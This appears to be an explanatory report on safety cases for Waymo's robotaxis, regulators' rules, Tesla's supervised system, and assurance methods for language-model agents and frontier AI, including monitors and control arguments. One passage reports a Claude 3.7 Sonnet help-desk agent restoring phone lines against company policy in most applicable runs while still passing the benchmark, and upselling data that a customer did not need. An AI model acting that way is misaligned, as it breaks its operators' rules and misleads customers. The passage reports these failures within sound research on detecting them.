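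The board combines the twelve results by judgement instead of calculating confidence in the whole argument, because Favarò and colleagues (2025) think that nobody can currently add up such different risks into one figure. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. This approach avoids the false precision of some methods for calculating confidence. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how poor a result the board would tolerate. They want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, and Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

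To reduce confirmation bias, Waymo has a team separate from its testers write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it. This is better than letting the testers assess their own work, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

### The crash record and its human benchmark

Waymo uses its crash record to check its safety case after release. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

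| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for average drivers over the same distance. The figures include crashes that other people caused.

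Waymo builds the benchmark for injury crashes in four steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes and official estimates of mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, because its own record counts each Waymo car in a crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100.
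3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.
4. It corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The correction in the last step raises the human rate by almost half, but the conclusion would hold without it, with a benchmark of about 2.56 and a reduction of about 74%.

The percentage reduction also depends as much on local drivers as on Waymo. Its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

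The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety equipment. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. Sobriety and attention are harder to account for because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo can compare its software with an attentive driver in simulation, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for the "careful and competent" driver that Britain has proposed as its standard.

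The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, reported its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, although the Austin sample was small.

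The close agreement on injury crashes is encouraging, but the two comparisons are not fully independent. Both use crash reports that Waymo files with the federal government and mileage that it discloses voluntarily, so missing crashes or inflated mileage would affect both. Other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for them.

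### What the mileage shows about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. A fleet that drove 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would still have a usual 95% interval of zero to 1.36 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. One fatal crash would raise the upper limit to 2.05.

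If the human death rate on the streets where Waymo operates is lower than the national rate, the company needs even more miles to show that its cars do better.

The record on serious injuries is much more informative. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If Waymo's serious crashes are as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers, its cars cause far fewer deaths. This is plausible, because alcohol cannot impair the software and Waymo designs the cars to obey speed limits. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

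However, those reconstructions began with crashes that human drivers had caused. They cannot measure the risk from mistakes that people seldom make, so they do not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths overall.

The software also changed over those 271.3 million miles. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), thinks this makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them between releases would leave too few for statistics. Both points are reasonable. The record is good evidence that Waymo's release process has produced software that is safe on city streets, but weaker evidence that the latest release is safe. It provides no measured crash rate for freeways.

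### The freeway suspension

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

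On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers the company's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

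Waymo says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that they posed little danger. If each of the four cars had had an even chance of hitting something, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none of them did. That figure assumes the cars' outcomes were independent, which is hardly true of the three cars in the same closure.

The ban is compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. A car that could not recognise a freeway closure might have the same record on city streets as one that could, so the city record provides almost no evidence about closures, as measured by Kemeny and Oppenheim's K.

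How the incidents fit into a safety case depends partly on the operating domain. If Waymo's domain includes freeways with roadworks, the cars failed inside it. If the domain excludes closed carriageways, the cars failed to recognise the domain's boundary, which the SACE argument covers under leaving the domain (G7). In both cases the car has to recognise cones, signs and barriers that may have appeared an hour earlier. Excluding all freeways makes the boundary much easier to recognise, because a map shows where each freeway begins.

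A flaw in the hazard analysis is a less likely explanation for the closure incident, because Waymo knew about construction zones by May and had described the hazard in its recall report. The DMV says cars continued to enter construction zones after the company's corrective measures, so the weak point was the evidence that those measures worked. A correction can handle simulated replays of every earlier incursion and still fail at the next closure because a contractor has placed the cones differently. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the company had found a defeater but answered it incorrectly.

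The police incident may reveal a gap in the hazard analysis. Passing a slower vehicle on a freeway is normally sensible, but it is dangerous when that vehicle is a patrol car driving slowly on purpose. A table of the car's decisions needs a separate entry for that situation, just as the shuttle's table needed one for reversing trucks.

The incidents also test Waymo's in-service monitoring, which can lead to a partial suspension. In November, California restricted Waymo's freeway driving before the company paused it elsewhere. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but another closure after more than a dozen earlier incursions was a reason to doubt the correction.

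Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Someone has to decide what failure rate counts as reliable. If the cars stayed out of 300 representative staged closures in a row, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence only that they enter fewer than one closure in 100. At a rate of one in 100, a fleet that met 50 closures a day would drive into one every two days on average.

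### What regulators require

California acts through permits, which it can restrict after an incident. Other authorities are writing rules that combine checks before release with monitoring afterwards:

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Evidence before release | Checks in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026, expected in force in January 2027 | Credible tests, audited safety management, and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Continuous monitoring and data recording |
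| European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 | Europe's first approval framework for automated driving systems | Tests of the whole system in chosen scenarios, within a stated operating domain | Surveillance after approval |
| Britain, Statement of Safety Principles | Draft | Behaviour that meets the standard of a careful and competent driver | Annual monitoring |
| United States, federal | Planned | Tests of "behavioral competencies" | Crash reports under existing federal rules |

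The UN rules require an audit of the company's safety management throughout the life of the system. An auditor of Waymo could ask about things that a one-day test could not reveal, such as who approved the return to freeways in July and what evidence they had that the correction worked.

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries adopted identical requirements under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating tests, but a vehicle that was poorly assessed in one country can then reach the roads of many others.

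The definition of harm is less settled. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds that the EU regulation and an earlier UN regulation define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but neither explicitly allows for a broader notion of harm. A car that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death through the delay without injuring anyone directly or appearing in crash statistics.

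Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the EU regulation for leaving uncertainty unresolved when a vehicle is approved. Regulators cannot fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in real conditions. They therefore limit its operating domain, test its overall behaviour and rely on surveillance after it enters the market. Eriksson concludes that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

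This description is fair, but it would fit almost any approval system for driverless cars, because no test before release can be long enough to measure their death rate. A regulator can limit the danger by restricting the fleet's size and mileage at first, as in a staged release. That does not answer the objection about consent, because someone repairing Route 101, unlike a passenger, cannot choose whether to be near a driverless car.

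Britain's draft principles mostly concern behaviour, so an inspector could object to a car driving in a closed lane without waiting for a crash. The draft is less useful for deciding how many such lapses are too many. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. ITS UK represents companies that would have to meet the standard, but its request is reasonable, because two inspectors who watched the same drive could easily disagree about whether it was careful and competent.

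The American government plans to specify tests for driverless cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) will first ask the public and industry which competencies these cars need. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can know for certain whether their vehicles comply. The agency hopes to finish this work before President Trump's current term ends. It has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and may change other rules written for human drivers, such as those on mirrors.

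Objective tests would prevent a company from choosing its own easy standard. They can also force companies to consider situations that have troubled driverless cars, such as construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes. But a list of competencies, like the prompts in UL 4600, mostly covers problems that someone has already encountered, so a car could pass every test and still be unsafe.

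### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to pay attention and take over when necessary. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 and has since argued for its adoption across the EU. The approval does not establish that the car can drive alone, though Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly said that the system will soon be fully autonomous. The UN's June rules do not cover assisted driving systems such as FSD.

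A supervised crash record measures the software and the driver together. Suppose cars using supervised driving software have one injury crash every five million miles, and each happens because the software makes an error that the driver fails to correct. Without a driver, the same software would have an injury crash every 500,000 miles if drivers had been catching 90% of its dangerous errors, or every 50,000 miles if they had been catching 99%. The supervised record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how safe the car would be without a driver.

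More supervised miles would make the combined crash rate more precise without separating the system's contribution from the driver's. Drivers may also switch the system off in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, so its record may come from easier conditions than a driverless car would face. A company that wants to use supervised driving as evidence for autonomy needs a record of every takeover, an analysis of what the car would have done next, and a correction for the conditions in which drivers chose not to use the system. Waymo needs a similar analysis for its current freeway tests, in which a specialist may brake before the car reaches a closure.

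Outside reviewers have little evidence to assess even the supervised claim for Tesla. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep safety review documents confidential. RDW says releasing them would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had also given several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW says it did not rely on those figures and ran its own extensive tests on closed tracks and public roads, but it has not explained how it measured performance or safety.

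RDW's own tests are better evidence than the manufacturer's statistics. But an approval is convincing only if RDW would probably have rejected a dangerous system, and outsiders cannot judge that without knowing the tests and the pass marks. In a related objection, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee that meets in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads throughout the EU because of one national approval.

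Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting the design of its software, but RDW could still publish how far it drove, which situations it tested, what counted as a failure and how many failures it saw. Other authorities could then assess the quality of the tests without learning much about how the software works. RDW might keep some exact scenarios secret so that manufacturers could not tune their systems to them.

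Waymo publishes enough data for anyone to recalculate its crash rates, but it doesn't publish the targets it uses to decide on a release. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the freeway release met those targets easily or narrowly.

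## Software agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model is a program in which the model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment service. Waymo can narrow its cars' operating domain by removing freeways from a map, but a software agent has no such map. Its user can ask for almost anything in ordinary language, and a developer can add a tool in an afternoon.

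Suppose the shuttle's operating company uses an agent to answer passengers' messages. If the agent can only read the timetable, the most likely harm is that someone misses a shuttle. If the company then connects it to the ticketing database and the payment system, the same model can pay out refunds or reveal where a passenger travels. These connections create new hazards without changing the model's test scores.

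An assessor has to say exactly which deployment the evidence concerns. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Xiaowei Huang, 2026) defines a deployment by six parts: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. A change to any part may change what the agent does. The company has least control over the environment, because it includes the users and the tasks they set.

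### Success rates and the mix of tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team whose tasks are 80% monitoring and 20% writing serving code could expect a success rate of 68% (0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%), while a team with the reverse mix could expect 36%.

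This is the same weighted sum as in the shuttle's failure table. For the first team, serving code makes up a fifth of the tasks but almost half of the failures (about 32 of every 100 tasks fail, and 15 of those are in serving code). Those failures may also matter more, since a mistake in serving code can reach every customer. To estimate risk, the team would need to know how many failures someone notices in time, which a success rate does not measure.

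The mix of tasks is also less stable for an agent than for a vehicle, because people give a better agent harder work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A team that moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones over those months would have seen its success rate rise only from 23% to 35%, although the agents' success rate had at least doubled on both. Results from March would have been poor evidence about the agents in use by October.

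### Autonomy set by permissions

A car's autonomy depends largely on its design, whereas a developer can change a software agent's autonomy by editing its permissions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
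|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, while the user can read its logs and switch it off |

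Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day with nobody watching. Other scales mix the two, such as one in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that starts with a single automated task and ends with all tasks performed without oversight. An agent that did one task without oversight could be hard to place on that scale.

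Without its attendant, the shuttle would be at Level 5, because its supervisor can only watch and stop it. An off-switch offers less protection when an agent handles money. If the passenger agent paid 200 wrong refunds a minute and an employee took three minutes to notice, the company would still have 600 payments to recover after switching the agent off.

At Level 4, the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The passenger agent would be at Level 4 whether the company listed every refund or only those above £1,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases. Its levels run from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can pass some of its authority to other agents. At A2 the agent needs approval for every consequential action, and at A3 it can take such actions alone within set limits. The passenger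 agent would be at A2 if every refund needed approval and at A3 if only those above £1,000 did.

Requiring approval helps only if the user thinks about each request before approving it. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve everything out of habit. They also point out that an agent that needs only one easy approval to do something dangerous is hardly safer than one that needs none.

One proposal is for an outside body to issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that it stays at or below that level. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either. For example, the certificate for an agent that serves passengers would lapse if the company connected it to a payment system.

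The proposed test for the level is less convincing because it measures how much help the agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability. In an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, a standby user gives it increasing help until it succeeds, and the kind of help determines the level. Suppose OpenAI's figures came from such tests and the threshold was 75%. The agent would be at Level 5 for monitoring training runs but lower for serving code, even if it had the same permissions for both. Raising the threshold to 80% would move it below Level 5 for monitoring too. An agent that paid refunds without approval or supervision and got half of them wrong would also score below Level 5. The agent's permissions and approval records are better evidence of who can intervene.

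### ARC and the problem with averages

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng and colleagues' levels with twelve risk scores. An assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on autonomy, scope of decisions, how far its actions chain together, authority to act, reach into other systems, how many people a mistake affects, memory, reversibility, control over other agents, sensitivity of data, risk from accumulated data, and routes by which data can leave. The result is one of three tiers, the highest of which calls for measures such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

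Averaging the twelve scores could easily hide a severe risk. An agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else averages 1.17. An agent with two scores of 3 and ten of 1 averages 1.33. ARC's boundary between low and medium risk is 1.5, so a classification by average alone would put both agents in the lowest tier.

Liu and colleagues prevent this with a "critical dimension" rule. A single score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, and so does Level 5 autonomy. Their illustrative results include:

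| Type of agent | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a surgical robot | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Buying and paying | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Answering questions from documents | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

The decision-support system is in Tier 3 only because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

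As written, the rule makes the average redundant. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a score of 2 already puts the agent in Tier 2. The highest score therefore sets the tier, unless the autonomy level raises it. This stops low scores from offsetting a high one, but it ignores risks that add up, so an agent with twelve scores of 2 is in the same tier as an agent with a single 2. Long-term memory also scores 3, which puts a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences from month to month in the same tier as a surgical robot.

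Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may seem too strict, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also acknowledge that different assessors may score the same agent differently. For example, they give their own buying and paying agent a 1 for authority to act, although it executes purchases and payments, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3 on the rubric. A score of 3 would move the agent to Tier 3.

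ARC's twelve scores cover the supervision and severity terms of the risk product, but none measures the share of situations the agent mishandles. A company can therefore use the tier to decide how much evidence to demand, as with the index in MIL-STD-882E, but not as an estimate of risk.

### Combining scores from several components

An agent usually has several components with separate test results, such as a language model, a store of documents and a search tool. Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to combine such results automatically. Its basic unit is a formal safety assertion, a record that ties a measured property to one exact version of a component, along with the method of measurement, the evidence and the conditions. Three kinds of rule connect these records:

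- Propagation calculates a new value when a component changes. If a chatbot has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95 and its developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80, the new value is (8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000, or 0.92.
- Aggregation combines components that work side by side. If two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
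- Dependency makes one claim conditional on others. The chatbot counts as truthful only if there is verified evidence that its documents are accurate and that its search finds the right ones.

Each example needs more caution than it gets. The 0.92 is the chance that a document picked at random is accurate. If 80% of users' questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80, or 0.83. The minimum can also be too optimistic. If the system works only when both models are right, and their scores are success rates, it may succeed as little as 40% of the time, because the two models could fail on different inputs. In the dependency rule, accurate documents and good search are necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient, because the language model can still misstate what the documents contain.

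The framework also covers the agent after deployment. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. A rate above 3% alerts the engineers, and a rate above 4% automatically restores the previous version. The alert is useful, but the previous version would probably do no better, because the likely cause of the rise is that users have started to ask about topics the documents do not cover.

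### Describing each action and its evidence

A score for each component says little about whether the agent had permission to do what it did. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, address this with the Agentic Service Calculus. Unlike the calculi that compute confidence, it is a small language for describing the steps a service may take and the records each step must leave. They developed it at Nokia Bell Labs for agents that manage computer networks. In ordinary words, their example runs:

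1. Check that the policy allows the request, and continue only if it does.
2. Admit the request.
3. Make a plan, noting the version of the model and how recent its information is.
4. Reserve the resources under a key that stays the same if the agent tries again.
5. Commit to the plan, after which the agent is accountable for its effects.
6. Record the request, the policy version, the plan and the keys.

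The same steps would work for a refund. Suppose the passenger agent sends £3 to a passenger and the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. If it tries again without a key, the passenger may get £6. A key lets the payment system recognise the second request as a repeat.

Before the agent runs, automatic checks on the description should reject any commitment with no policy decision behind it, and any retry that lacks such a key when repeating the action would have a further effect. Once the agent is running, a separate observer checks for missing records. Erman and colleagues treat a missing record as a gap in the assurance itself, because without it the company may be unable to justify or reverse an action.

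The language does not test whether a decision was sensible. If the policy allows refunds for late shuttles and the agent misreads the timetable, it can pay the wrong person and leave perfect records. Erman and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks and fabricated evidence. They do not give the full grammar and have so far only proposed how to validate the design. They specify what would count against it, for example if adaptive recording stored nearly as much as a complete log.

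### A ledger of what the tests established

Huang's ledger starts from the requirements. Each entry, called an obligation, names a deployment, a requirement, the situations in which it applies and the standard of proof. There are three standards:

- Exact: the requirement holds in every run, under stated assumptions.
- Suite: it applied often enough in a named set of tests, and the agent never broke it.
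- Risk: the probability of breaking it is below a limit, with a stated level of confidence.

The ledger then marks the obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. An obligation is unaddressed if none of the available methods could settle it.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs of a simulated telephone company's help desk, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as the agent. He added one method at a time:

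| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | Whether the agent reached the expected outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of the company's policy | 391 |
| Support checker | Actions that the agent's own information does not support | 401 |
| Trained monitor | Early signs of failure | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended, restored the phone line anyway and got full marks, because the benchmark required only that it transfer the customer to a person at the end. The agent broke the rule against restoring a line after the contract has ended in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30. In another run, the agent found twice that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, said so, and then sold the customer more data for $2. This broke no written rule, and only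 the support checker could show what was wrong with the sale.

The 407 flagged runs do not mean that the agent was dangerous in 89% of runs. More than half of the counted rule breaches come from four checks in which Huang's rule checker used fault records the agent never saw. The last six runs the monitor added may be false alarms, since the benchmark passed all six. The 49 unflagged runs may still contain failures that none of the methods checks for.

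The ledger's rules for combining evidence are deliberately strict. Tests that bound the rate of failed outcomes at 5% don't measure policy breaches in runs with good outcomes, so those must be measured separately. If their rate is at most 3%, the total rate of breaches is at most 8%. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, their sum has 95% confidence. The rule adds the two rates and the two 2.5% chances of error, so it doesn't require independence.

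Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent evidence. The agent never made more than one tool call in a message in the 456 runs. If the runs were independent, this would put an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of runs in which it does so. But the runs cover only 114 tasks, four times each, and counting tasks instead of runs raises the limit to 2.6%.

Evidence also applies only to the deployment it came from. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, a program that checks each call before it takes effect, and the gate rejected all of them. The agent with the gate therefore meets the prohibition exactly, provided that every call passes through the gate, but the agent without it still does not. The old runs do not show what the agent would do after a refusal. It might apologise or look for another way to restore the line.

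### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

A company may test several agents separately and then connect them. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that the connected agents can be unsafe even when every test correctly found its agent safe. His model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which says that certain capabilities together produce another. To find what an agent can reach, an assessor starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the result contains no forbidden capability.

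Three capabilities are enough for the proof: *a*, *b* and a forbidden capability *f*. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together produce *f*.

- The first agent has only *a*. The rule also needs *b*, so the agent reaches nothing new and is safe.
- The second agent has only *b* and is safe for the same reason.
- Together they have *a* and *b*, so the rule applies and they reach *f*.

The failure can occur only if some rule needs at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, one member of the pair could already reach anything the two could reach together. Spera found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools. This figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous, because most joint dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

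In this example, the Composable Assurance Framework could give each agent a score of 1 for being unable to reach *f*. The minimum and any weighted average of the two scores would also be 1, so either rule would wrongly pass the pair. A developer could write a better aggregation rule, but it would have to use the capabilities themselves. ARC gives a group the highest tier of any member, so two Tier 1 agents would form a Tier 1 group.

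The Agentic Service Calculus would catch the problem only if the policy for some step covered the combination. Otherwise, each agent could have permission for everything it did and keep complete records while the problem went uncaught. Erman and colleagues acknowledge that agents can fail together even when each conforms on its own.

The ledger gives the best result because the two agents together count as a new deployment. Evidence about each agent therefore does not carry over to the pair, and the claim that the pair cannot reach *f* stays unestablished. This avoids the wrong conclusion but does not reveal the danger, since the ledger would have no entry for *f* if nobody had listed it as forbidden.

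Once the rules are known, the assessor can solve this simply by pooling the capabilities of all the agents and working out what the pool can reach. Spera's alternative is to list the smallest unsafe combinations in advance, here only *a* with *b*, and reject any group that contains one. That list can become very long. If *f* needed ten ingredients and two different capabilities could supply each one, the list would have 1,024 entries.

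The same calculation applies when a single agent receives a new tool, because giving *b* to an agent that has *a* also produces *f*. Adding *a* to an agent with no capabilities gives it one, while adding *a* to an agent that has *b* gives it two, *a* and *f*. Spera's example therefore contradicts his claim elsewhere in the paper that added capabilities bring diminishing returns. A developer who expected each new tool to matter less than the last could miss a tool that makes the agent dangerous.

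Spera says the underlying mathematics is not new, and security engineers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. The difficulty is listing the rules, because a general agent can write programs and use websites, so its developers may not know every combination that leads to *f*. A safety case that relies on such a list therefore makes assumption A1 from the shuttle's first safety case, that the list of hazards is complete.

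Restricting how agents call one another removes some of the danger without a complete list. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions and narrows its permissions whenever it delegates. An agent acting for another may use only the tools that both may use. If one agent may use tool *a* but not tool *b*, and a second may use *b*, the first could not gain access to *b* by calling the second. But the two could still pass results through a shared folder, so the company would need a control there as well. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, missing about one in 19, and still completed 86.9% of tasks.

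### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier AI, face a broader version of these problems because one model may run inside thousands of different agents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) distinguishes three arguments that a developer might make. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a given harm (inability), that it could but safeguards prevent it (control), or that it could but people can trust it not to (trustworthiness).

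The top claim of one inability argument about cyberattacks is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this: the model gives attackers no real help with conventional attacks, and it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. In an Assurance 2.0 calculation for a fragment of the argument with only seven components, all of them necessary, each component needed about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%. Multiplying the seven figures gives 95.2%, and subtracting the seven doubts of 0.7% from 100% gives 95.1%.

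Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify 99.3% confidence in claims about what attackers will do. To make such estimates more transparent, they suggest using language models in place of the panel of experts who give probabilities in the Delphi method. Other people could then repeat the exercise and read the models' reasoning. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

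Inability arguments also weaken as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. A developer whose model can plainly cause harm has to rely on arguments about control or trustworthiness instead.

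A developer could make a more modest claim, for example that the probability of damage above a stated sum is below a stated limit. Such a claim is easier to support than one that rules out unacceptable risk, and it shows a regulator how much risk remains. Barrett and colleagues also think that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments with 92% confidence each would leave a doubt of 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, which is low enough for one of the seven components. But two tests of one model may not be independent, because both may assume, for example, that the testers gave it good enough tools.
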